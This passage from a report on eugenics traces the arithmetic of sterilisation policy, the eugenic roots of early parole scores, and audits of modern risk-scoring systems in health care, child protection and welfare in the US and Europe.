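Britain's Eugenics Society, which was campaigning for a law on voluntary sterilisation, distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president asked him for a further pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to impress doctors. The doctors were not impressed, and the psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold replied that only about one in 20 people certified as "mentally deficient" had a parent who was also certified, so sterilising certified people could reduce the number of such people by at most 5% in a generation.

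Tredgold's figure of 5% came close to testing the theory. With random mating and 1% of people affected, 19% of those with the condition should have an affected parent (1 − 0.9²). Neither he nor Fisher seems to have made this comparison. It would not have been decisive, because many affected parents could have gone through life uncertified. But the proposed law covered only certified people, so Tredgold's 5% was a better guide to what it could achieve. By October 1930 Fisher had noticed that the society's campaigners were afraid to mention his number, and they left it out of their next pamphlet. Parliament rejected the bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

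The American programmes were much too small to achieve even Fisher's 17%. If 1% of the 1930 US population of 123 million had the condition, roughly 1.2 million people were affected. Recorded sterilisations came to about 64,000 in more than half a century, or 5% of that number. Even if everyone sterilised had two harmful copies of the gene, the condition would have become less than 1% rarer in a generation. Nobody could have detected such a small change. In Britain, the number of certified "defectives" almost doubled in the two decades before 1929, which is far too fast for heredity and presumably reflects how hard officials were looking.

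Paul argues, as she and the biologist Hamish Spencer did in 1998, that eugenics did not rest on a mathematical mistake. The geneticists who discovered how slowly selection works were eugenicists and remained so. H. S. Jennings, who explained the problem to the American public, still wrote that "every case saved is a gain". Several countries passed compulsory sterilisation laws in the 1930s, long after the arithmetic was public. Many supporters of such laws did not care whether the condition was hereditary, because they thought institutions cost too much and the patients made bad parents.

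Paul admits that she studied mainly prominent geneticists, who may not have been typical, but Butler's indifference to heredity at Sonoma fits her account well. The arithmetic refuted Davenport's promise of quick results and gave critics a good argument. However, someone who valued any reduction, however small, could accept the arithmetic and still favour sterilisation.

### When the label measures something else

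"Feeble-minded" was supposed to describe intelligence, but doctors also applied it to poverty and sexual conduct. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. It is also a concern with modern risk scores, because a model can predict its label very well even when the label is a poor measure of what people care about.

Arrests have this weakness as a proxy for crime, and so does the removal of a child from home as a proxy for harm to the child. Officials can remove a child who would have been safe at home, and harm that nobody reports does not appear in the records. A model that predicts removals is therefore partly predicting what officials will do.

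*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) challenges the common view that a model should use all the information available. If police patrol some districts more heavily, adding a person's district to the model may improve predictions of arrest without making it any clearer who commits crimes.

The best-known example of a bad label comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs covered about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, using its scores, the data behind them and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539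 White patients.

The program automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. It did not use race, but Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

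The cause was the label, because the program predicted each patient's cost in the following year on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost almost the same, so an auditor who compared scores only with costs would have passed the program. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

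To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures come from a simulation that swapped patients according to their actual illnesses. The researchers also trained models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The improvement was smaller than in the simulation because a model has to predict illnesses in advance and will get some of them wrong.

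The doctors who reviewed the referrals did little to correct the problem. Black patients were 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. By one measure this removed 86% of the bias, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The researchers also offered other organisations free help with their programs, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports. In December 2024 an international group published *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency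 in health datasets*. It recommends that anyone who releases a health dataset point out labels at high risk of bias, including proxies such as cost used to estimate need. The recommendations are voluntary, so they help only where people follow them.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because the hospital's records included blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills. A eugenic file rarely contained an independent measure, because most of it came from people who already considered the patient "unfit". Carrie Buck's school reports were an independent measure, but her lawyer never showed them to the court.

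### If the prediction had been accurate

Even if a doctor could have known for certain that a patient's child would have a low IQ, the state would still have needed a reason to operate. Holmes assumed in *Buck v. Bell* that the findings about the Buck family were true, so correcting them does not answer his argument that the state could demand a sacrifice from Carrie Buck. One can reject that argument without knowing any genetics, because she had done nothing wrong and the injury was permanent. His comparison of sterilisation with vaccination is also poor, since a vaccine normally protects the person who receives it.

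Knowing that a condition is hereditary is not enough to predict how severe it will be. Penrose later studied phenylketonuria, a recessive condition that can cause severe intellectual disability. Children with it can now largely avoid the disability by following a special diet from infancy. In 1934 he had questioned whether any group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, since a trait that is a handicap in one environment may be useful in another.

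Sterilisation differs from quarantine, which a defender could cite as another case of governments restricting innocent people on the basis of a prediction, in this case that someone may be infectious. A quarantine ends, and it protects people who already exist from a disease they could catch. The disagreement is about how much weight a person's rights should have against a benefit to others. Paul thinks opinion on this question changed. In the 1920s most people who understood the arithmetic took it as a reason to look for carriers. By the 1970s it seemed to prove that eugenics was futile, because people had come to value individual rights more highly.

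The same prediction can be a good reason for a person to choose the operation. A British man whom Aylward and McGuire call Mr H was born with deformed hands and feet. After his sixth child was born with a similar condition, he asked the Eugenics Society for help, and a surgeon sterilised him in February 1931. Mr H did not need to prove that a seventh child would be affected, because he was deciding for himself.

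*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) argues that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical problems unsolved. What an agency does with a flag matters as much as whether the flag is correct. The hospital program gave flagged patients a nurse and more appointments, so its errors mainly harmed the people it missed. When a flag leads to an operation that the person does not want, acting on even a correct prediction harms them.

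## Does statistical risk scoring descend from eugenics?

In the 1920s, while American courts were upholding compulsory sterilisation, a few researchers began scoring prisoners on how likely they were to break parole. Several of these researchers belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and some of the factors they counted came from eugenic theories of crime. There is good evidence that eugenics influenced these early scores, but it is much harder to show that statistical risk scoring in general comes from eugenics, because insurance companies were already setting premiums by risk group in the 1880s.

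### Prison sentences without a fixed end

*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) makes the most detailed case that statistical risk scoring descends from eugenics. It starts with indeterminate sentencing, under which a prisoner faced a long maximum term, often ten or twenty years, and a parole board decided when to let him out.

Parole is older than eugenics. In the early nineteenth century, officials in Australia found that convicts worked harder if good behaviour could earn them an earlier release. American reformatories later adopted the idea and promised to turn prisoners into law-abiding citizens. When some prisoners did not change, supporters of the system explained the failures with the theory of the "born criminal", which held that the worst offenders were defective by nature. Many criminologists came to think that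 parole boards should release normal prisoners quickly and hold incorrigible ones for as long as the law allowed, even if their crimes were minor.

Prison also stopped people from having children. Hastings Hart, an official at the Russell Sage Foundation, wrote in 1913 that sterilisation was "at best a partial remedy", since only one of the eight states with sterilisation laws was using its law. He wanted prisons to move "feeble-minded" inmates into colonies and keep them there permanently.

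Ten years later his son, Hornell Hart, proposed the first parole score. Another researcher had compared men who kept their parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who broke it, and concluded that the roughly 60 facts in their files did not help the parole board. Hart replied that the board could have halved the number of violations by using those facts properly. He suggested giving each man a "prognostic score" and looking up how men with similar scores had behaved, but he did not build a score himself. Hart shared his father's eugenic beliefs and wrote that the children of "the weak-minded, the diseased and the criminal" would poison the race.

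### Burgess's 21 factors

Illinois was the first state to use a statistical risk score. In 1926 prisoners there murdered a deputy warden, and police searching his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles. The governor appointed a commission to review the parole system. One of its members, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, published a scoring method in the commission's 1928 report.

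*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess scored parolees. He took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons and sorted them by 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. For each category within a factor, he calculated the share of men who had broken parole. A man received one point for every factor on which his category had broken parole less often than average. If 28% of all the men had broken parole but only 20% of those with steady jobs, for instance, a steady job would earn a point. A high score indicated a lower risk of breaking parole, and all factors counted equally.

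The results for 1,000 men from Joliet prison were as follows:

| Points | Men | Broke parole | Major violations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% | 28.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% | 43.7% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% | 64.0% |

The table was not much use for predicting what a particular man would do. Of the 1,000 men, 285 broke parole, so someone who predicted that every man would succeed would have been wrong 285 times. Predicting failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer would have reduced the errors to 243, an improvement of 15% (calculated here from the table). Schuessler reports an average improvement of 16% across 22 published tables.

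Several of the factors reflected eugenic ideas. Burgess counted a man's race or nationality, a psychiatrist's classification of his personality, and his mental age, which doctors used to diagnose "feeble-mindedness". He also assigned each man a "criminal type", such as occasional or habitual offender, and a "social type", such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. Neighbourhood was another factor, and Burgess's private notes list "negro neighborhoods" as a category.

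Stevenson and Cox also note that almost everything in the score was known when the man was sentenced. The only facts it included about his time in prison were the number of months he had served and his record of punishments, so it could hardly measure whether he had reformed. They think it ranked men by a criminal tendency that Burgess took to be fixed. But the early researchers may simply have used whatever information was on hand, as critics at the time complained.

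The evidence about Burgess's own beliefs is direct. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society and served on the board of its journal. The 1924 edition of a textbook he co-wrote reprinted Charles Davenport's promise that segregation would bring quick results, seven years after Punnett had refuted it with arithmetic.

The evidence that these beliefs shaped Burgess's score is circumstantial, as Stevenson and Cox largely accept. Few of the early researchers stated a eugenic purpose, so Stevenson and Cox look for eugenic influence in the language and assumptions of the studies. Burgess was best known for explaining crime by poverty and social disorder in city neighbourhoods. His 1928 report also described a study in which prisoners did better on intelligence tests than soldiers, which hardly supports the view that criminals were mentally defective.

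Several Illinois prisons adopted the score from 1933, and Burgess's former students went to work there as "actuaries". One of them, Clark Tibbitts, had published his own version in 1931, with "white marks" for favourable facts and "black marks" for unfavourable ones. A man got a black mark for being Black, for being "feeble-minded" and for coming from a Black neighbourhood. The rules themselves counted race against prisoners, so there is no need to infer anything from Tibbitts's private views.

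Later results did not fit the idea that the scores measured an inborn type. Researchers who checked 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 found that violation rates had fallen at every score since Illinois drew up its 1938 table. Prisoners' inherited natures could not have changed that fast, and Schuessler puts the fall down to changes in society. Lloyd Ohlin, who worked for the state as a "sociologist-actuary" and wrote *Selection for Parole* (1951), found that 12 of the factors predicted as well as all 21. The six most useful concerned attitudes towards crime. Illinois kept the method but switched to a 12-factor version.

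### The Gluecks

Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, a married couple at Harvard, were more openly eugenic than Burgess. They traced about 500 men released from the Massachusetts Reformatory and reported in 1930 that 80% had failed, although they counted some non-criminal behaviour as failure. Their score for men used six factors: three about the offence and criminal record, two about work habits and one about mental abnormality. They weighted the best predictors more heavily. They left out race and nationality, perhaps because the Gluecks themselves came from Jewish immigrant families, a group eugenicists often looked down on.

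An auditor who saw only this list of factors would find little trace of eugenics. But the Gluecks believed that some people broke the law because of "inadequate biologic equipment". They wanted a panel of psychiatrists and other medical experts to take over sentencing from judges, with the power to hold dangerous people for life if necessary. The score was meant to help the panel decide whom to release.

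The Gluecks went further in their 1934 study of 500 women from a reformatory. They called the women a "swarm of defective, diseased, antisocial misfits" and recommended sterilisation and imprisonment to prevent "irresponsible breeding". The book also contains a prediction table for women, based on factors such as school progress, steady employment and mental abnormality. The Gluecks wanted to abolish maximum sentences so that the state could imprison women in the worst-scoring groups for life. Of the tools Stevenson and Cox describe, this table is the most clearly connected to controlling who had children.

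It also seems to have had little practical effect. Illinois was the only state that used parole scores before the 1960s, and it used versions of Burgess's. A later Glueck score, meant to identify future delinquents in elementary school, reached at least a handful of schools. Evaluators found that the score predicted delinquency, but that the programmes for the children it identified mostly failed to prevent it. Parole boards therefore did not pass the most explicitly eugenic tool on to their successors.

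Burgess's technical influence is easier to establish. Designers of simple scores still use his equal-points system, which they call the "Burgess method", and a 2005 guide for juvenile courts described it as popular. Stevenson and Cox show that today's criminal justice scores descend from the work of people who accepted eugenic ideas, but not that those ideas were necessary to invent risk scoring.

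### Wider claims about data and welfare

Van Toorn and Soldatić (2024) extend the argument beyond criminal justice to child protection, immigration and disability benefits. In *Disablism, racism and the spectre of eugenics in digital welfare*, they argue that automated systems in all three areas perpetuate divisions that eugenic race science originally shaped.

Their child-protection example is a scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which signs of disability in a family's records could raise its score by up to three points on a 20-point scale. This scoring does resemble Fred Butler's reasoning about "feeble-minded" mothers at Sonoma. On immigration, they compare the intelligence tests that officials once gave new arrivals with Australian plans to automate checks on visa applicants' health and character. Their third example is the Australian disability benefit, for which applicants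 must score at least 20 points for a single type of impairment.

Van Toorn and Soldatić describe similarities between past and present, but they do not trace how any method passed from eugenicists to the agencies that now use these systems. They acknowledge that the systems are not explicitly eugenic. They also date the sorting of benefit claimants into deserving and undeserving to the English Poor Laws of 1834, almost half a century before the British scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The disability test therefore has at least one older source.

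The media scholar Anita Say Chan makes a bolder claim in *Predatory Data* (2025), which connects the anti-immigration and eugenics movements of the nineteenth century with today's mass surveillance and algorithmic discrimination. According to Publishers Weekly's review, she sees the data economy as a "direct product" of eugenics. One of her examples is Downieville, a California mining town where the authorities kept Chinese residents under surveillance from 1890 to 1930 because eugenicists believed the community had hereditary vices.

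Downieville is good evidence that eugenicists collected data on people they feared, but data collection has other origins. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, credit Galton with a major role in social statistics, but they also note that rulers have counted their subjects since the first farming societies, and that modern statistics grew out of governments' need to manage large populations and natural resources. Chan herself describes feminists and immigrants who developed their own ways of using data more than a century ago. If people who rejected eugenics were also gathering data, the "direct product" claim is too simple.

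### Is correlation itself eugenic?

The most sweeping version of the argument traces the mathematics itself to eugenics. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and risk models detect such patterns. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026), a critique of facial recognition, cites the media theorist Wendy Chun's argument that correlation comes from eugenic attempts to "breed" a better future. On this view, a system's default assumptions can encode segregation even if race is not one of its variables.

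The historical claim is largely right. Galton sorted sweet pea seeds into seven groups by weight and sent them to friends to grow. The offspring of unusually heavy or light seeds tended to be closer to the average, a pattern he called regression. He studied the peas mainly to learn about human heredity. Karl Pearson, who developed correlation further, held a professorship of eugenics that Galton funded.

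But people have used these methods for very different purposes. Novak and colleagues used a form of regression to measure how much more often California's institutions sterilised Latina patients. David Heron, who worked at the Galton Laboratory, used statistics to expose bad eugenic research. If a eugenic origin discredited a method, it would discredit their work too.

Chun's point about segregation is stronger, and it does not depend on who invented correlation. Anyone with a model's records can check whether a proxy such as district makes the model treat racial groups differently. Da Hora argues further that better accuracy cannot fix facial recognition, because the harm lies in treating a set of numbers as a person's identity. Someone could accept this objection without tracing the practice to Galton.

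### The insurance companies

Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a different account of the origins of statistical risk scoring, centred on insurance. In 1881, two years before Galton coined the word "eugenics", American life insurance companies began charging customers different rates by race. Prudential and Metropolitan charged Black customers more, citing their higher average death rates.

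Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, introduced a bill to ban the practice in 1884. Its opponents quoted death statistics. Chappelle and his allies answered that past deaths were a poor guide to what Black Americans could achieve in the future. The bill passed, and five other states later passed similar laws.

Burgess's method resembles the insurers' more than Galton's. As Schuessler describes it, Burgess only calculated failure rates by category and added up points, which Schuessler compares with a life insurance statistician estimating the risk of death at different ages. Ochigame, by contrast, describes the Chicago sociologists as proposing regression for parole decisions. The two traditions soon mixed. By 1931 George Vold was using a correlation to compare weighted and unweighted parole scores, and by 1954 others were choosing the weights by a form of regression.

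The history of insurance is hardly better than that of eugenics, but it shows that a company could penalise people for their race, and defend the result as sound statistics, without planning to control who had children. In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists objected to how insurers grouped people by risk. The industry responded with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, which made an accurate price fair by definition.

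### Do the origins matter?

The usual reply is that a practice can have bad origins and still be worth keeping. Stevenson and Cox agree, and call the opposite view the "genetic fallacy". They add that a statistical score is not necessarily worse than a judge's intuition, and that a judge without a score could follow the same eugenic logic. The superintendents who chose patients for sterilisation in California relied on their own opinions and had no risk score.

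Stevenson and Cox worry about how courts use risk scores today. Officials still lock people up partly for what they might do, and Stevenson and Cox suspect that "high risk" can work as a modern term for "born criminal". They admit this is hard to prove, since few people now say such things openly.

Stevenson and Cox cite two legal scholars who, writing years earlier, came close to answering the comparison with eugenics. Sandra Mayson argues that concerns about bias would be much smaller if agencies used scores to offer people support. Christopher Slobogin would allow preventive detention only for someone whose chance of soon committing a serious violent crime is above 50%. Stevenson and Cox concede that such a rule might separate detention from its eugenic roots, because it would depend on immediate danger, not on a judgement about what kind of person someone is.

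Very few people would meet Slobogin's standard. In Burgess's table, the 25 men with the lowest scores were the only group more likely than not to commit a major violation, and the table does not show how many of those violations were violent. By this report's rough comparison, which Slobogin does not make, a board could have detained at most 25 of the 1,000 men. Stevenson and Cox object that even a strict rule could produce racial disparities, because violence is connected with poverty and inequality.

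Much of the disagreement comes from confusing descent with analogy. Showing that a practice descends from eugenics requires historical evidence of how people passed on ideas or methods, while showing that it is analogous to eugenic selection requires comparing how the two work. A practice can meet one test without meeting the other. Race-based insurance rates resembled eugenic classification but did not descend from it. The regression that Novak and colleagues used does descend from Galton's work, but they used it to measure the damage done by eugenics.

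For an audit, only the analogy matters. Burgess's table covers only men whom the board had released, so some outcomes are unobserved, as they are in the sterilisation files. An auditor who finds this gap in a modern score has to handle it the same way whether or not the designer knew of Burgess's work.

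## Which systems flag people as high risk today, and what have audits of them found?

Public agencies use risk scores today mainly to decide whom to investigate. They score parents reported for neglect, benefit claimants and, less directly, residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods. Auditors found that several European welfare systems flagged women, people of foreign origin or people on low incomes more often than others, and some agencies then switched their systems off. By contrast, racial gaps in child protection investigations narrowed in one Pennsylvania county after it introduced a score. Auditors have seldom measured how these systems treat disabled people, although disability was the official ground for most eugenic sterilisations.

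### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline use it for reports that they may legally dismiss, including those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Such reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the county's Department of Human Services in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

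The tool draws on a county data warehouse, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) described as holding more than 640 million records on about a million people. The records cover mental health care, drug and alcohol treatment, jail, juvenile justice, public benefits and schools. According to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers analysed about 800 details from such records for nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014.

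The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. An early version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the developers dropped this because a second report need not mean serious abuse. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but removal is only a proxy for harm. *AI Mismatches* (2025) adds that the score concerns long-term risk, while hotline staff are trying to judge whether a child is safe now.

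Each report gets a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software selects dismissal. Supervisors can override both defaults and often do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

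The county's research summary compares three studies of how such tools changed the gap between Black and White children. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince did the county's own evaluation. Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed the county's data independently, and Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado.

| Study | Place | Reduction in the gap in investigations | Reduction in the gap in removals from home |
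|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Allegheny | 32% | 100% |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Allegheny | 46% | 73% |
| Grimon and Mills | Larimer | 50% | not reported |

A simple comparison of the years before and after 2016 could have picked up the effects of other changes in the county, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also tracked the racial gap among reports that the tool did not affect, as a benchmark. They estimated that among the highest-scoring reports the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The 100% figure for removals is less certain. The county's summary of that evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), calls the evidence that the gap disappeared "suggestive".

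The Colorado trial has the strongest design of the three because the timing of when staff saw a score was randomised. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that the tool cut investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise. In Colorado, the clearest improvement was among children with low scores, whereas in Allegheny the gap narrowed by more than average among those with the highest scores. The two counties may therefore have reached similar overall results in different ways. The Colorado trial found no gaps in investigations by sex, ethnicity or income.

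Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined what would have happened if hotline staff had followed the score every time. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises their finding that this would have led to racially biased decisions, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding the score. This is compatible with the county's finding because the two studies made different comparisons. The county compared staff who had a score with staff who had none, while Carnegie Mellon compared staff who had a score with the score alone. Staff could decide more evenly with the score than without it, even if following it every time would be harsher on Black families than the decisions staff actually made.

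The Carnegie Mellon team depended on the county for its data. According to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), county employees told the researchers on 19 April 2022 that the county used a different dataset for its own analysis. Eight days later, the employees sent a new file that marked the families that already had an open case. The researchers didn't have this marker when they wrote their paper, so they had to work out for themselves which reports to exclude.

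*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that after the tool was introduced, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. The gap therefore narrowed partly because more White families were investigated, which is an improvement only if those families needed investigating. All these studies start from the reports that reached the hotline, so they would miss any tendency of teachers, doctors or neighbours to report Black families more readily.

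### Disability and public services in the Allegheny score

Most of the records in the data warehouse come from public services, so a parent who goes to a publicly funded clinic appears in it, while one who sees a private therapist may not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports the objection that such records indicate poverty more than danger, and that the tool therefore directs extra scrutiny at poor families. The developers reply that using the records may be justified because they make the predictions more accurate. This does not fully answer the objection, because if judges remove children from poor families more readily, data about poverty will improve the predictions for that reason.

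The 2020 study found that, among reports the score marked for mandatory investigation, the investigation rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Staff therefore seem to have treated flagged families from rich and poor areas alike, but this does not show whether poor families were more likely to be flagged in the first place.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined how the designers built the tool. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funded both, the groups objected to the use of behavioural-health data, which often includes disability status, and to the lack of any way to amend old records. They also criticised "risk by association". The designers had combined scores across a household, so one member's history could raise the score for everyone. Signs of disability could add three points, enough to take a family from 15 to the threshold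 of 18.

Associated Press reporters obtained the lists of data behind several child-welfare tools and found that some specifically flagged parents' disabilities. They also reported on Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple with developmental disabilities. The authorities took the couple's eight-month-old daughter after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished, Youth Today reports. The Hackneys and their lawyer suspect that one such tool marked them as dangerous because of their disabilities. The case is poor evidence for that, because the baby's condition would probably have led to an investigation even without a score.

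The US Justice Department was scrutinising the Allegheny tool, according to an Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023). The report says that Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, filed a complaint in October 2022 for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. According to Beaver County Radio, investigators were examining whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against disabled people or other protected groups. The developers replied that their work was transparent and their models public. Neither report describes a finding against the county, which still lists the tool as in use.

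The county's evidence on race does not settle the complaint about disability, because none of the three studies in its table gives a figure for any gap between disabled and other parents. An auditor could calculate one by comparing the two groups' investigation rates, but would need to identify disabled parents from a source other than the treatment records that feed the score. Otherwise the audit would count disabled parents who had never used public services as non-disabled.

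### The county's case for the score

The county mainly argues that hotline staff made worse decisions without the tool. Before 2016, they investigated almost half of the reports that the tool would have scored lowest and dismissed one in four of those it would have scored highest. This comparison is partly circular, because it uses the tool's score to decide which reports were risky.

A comparison from California avoids some of that problem. Researchers took the 7% of children whom a similar model ranked as riskiest and an equally large group chosen with a checklist that social workers fill in by hand. In the model's group, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% in the checklist's group. An official later confirmed an allegation of abuse for 33.0% of the model's group and 12.8% of the checklist's. Both outcomes are still official decisions, but confirmed abuse is not the same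 outcome that the Allegheny model is trained on.

Results on accuracy in Allegheny itself were mixed. The 2019 evaluation found that accuracy may have slightly decreased on one measure.

Other agencies have followed the county. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that at least 11 states had jurisdictions using such tools. Agencies differed on whether families should know their scores. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* quotes a manager in Larimer County who thought it "unethical not to share the score with families", while Oregon did not share its scores with them.

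### Dutch welfare: nationality as a warning sign

The most damaging case in Europe began in 2013, when the Dutch tax authority introduced a model to find false claims for childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reviews this case along with others in nine countries. The model used Dutch nationality as an input and was more likely to flag parents who didn't have it. It also adjusted itself as new results came in, and increasingly focused on lower-income households.

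The authority investigated parents whom the model flagged. It ordered parents to repay money they did not owe, sometimes over a minor error or a missing document. Amnesty concluded in an earlier report that the model discriminated directly by race, and that single parents on low incomes were hit especially hard. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An auditor could find the problem with nationality without statistics, because it was on the list of inputs. No comparable problem was visible in the text of the eugenic statutes. The Dutch government still uses nationality. Amnesty reports that the Dutch foreign ministry scores short-stay visa applications on seven characteristics, including nationality, and sends those with higher scores for closer examination.

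Rotterdam used a more elaborate model between 2017 and 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The model had 315 inputs, including sex, age, family situation, command of Dutch and caseworkers' subjective comments. It was trained on about 12,700 earlier investigations, each labelled by whether officials had found a breach of the rules. Investigators started with the people who scored highest, and an investigation could end in a cut in benefits or a demand for repayment.

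The city suspended the model in 2021 after its audit office warned about biased results. The journalists' organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* later obtained the model, along with training data that the city had released by accident. They could then change one detail of an invented claimant at a time and see how the score changed, which few outside auditors can do. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score. The comments in the files share a weakness with Carrie Buck's case, because a caseworker who already distrusted a claimant could write that distrust into the data.

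### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. The designers used only 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out sex, age and nationality, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes. They took the training labels from about 3,400 past investigations.

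In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The designers then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others so that a group's history of investigations had less influence on the model. This largely closed the gap in tests.

The city then ran a pilot in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city abandoned it in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published the results in June 2025 after the city gave them access.

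The pilot is good evidence that a model can pass a fairness test on old files and fail on new ones. It is weaker evidence that a fair model is impossible, because 3,400 investigations are not many to learn from and may have differed from the applications that arrived in 2023. Unlike the sterilisation boards, Amsterdam decided in advance what would count as failure and stopped when the results were bad.

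### Sweden and France

From at least 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to look for benefit fraud. The system gave each applicant a risk score and sent high-scoring cases to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, with Amnesty's support, found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people born abroad or with parents born abroad, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

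The Swedish government's social insurance inspectorate had warned in 2018 that the system did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected its analysis. After the journalists published in November 2024, the data protection authority opened an investigation. The authority closed the case because the agency took the system out of use, so there was no official ruling on whether the system had been lawful.

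France's family benefits agency still uses a risk score to find overpayments. It has rated recipients between 0 and 1 since 2010, and their households now contain 32 million people. The higher the score, the more likely an investigator is to check the claim. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained earlier versions of the code in 2023 and found that a low income, unemployment, a high rent relative to income, living in a deprived neighbourhood, and working while having a disability all raised the score.

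Some of these details may point to honest mistakes. A disabled person with a job may have to report changing earnings under complicated rules, and will make more errors than someone whose income never changes. If the label counts every overpayment, the model will learn to flag people with complicated claims. An agency could use these flags to offer help with the forms, but here they lead to an investigation.

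La Quadrature, Amnesty and 13 other organisations took the agency to France's highest administrative court in October 2024, and ten more joined later. The agency published the code of its current model on 15 January 2026. Amnesty says the claimants obtained an internal study from 2025 that acknowledged the discriminatory effects, and gave it to the court.

### Universal Credit in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. An advance is a loan for someone waiting for a first payment. The model was trained on earlier cases, and a caseworker decides each request it flags. Older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities fared worse under the model, according to evidence that the Public Law Project, a legal charity,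 gave to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

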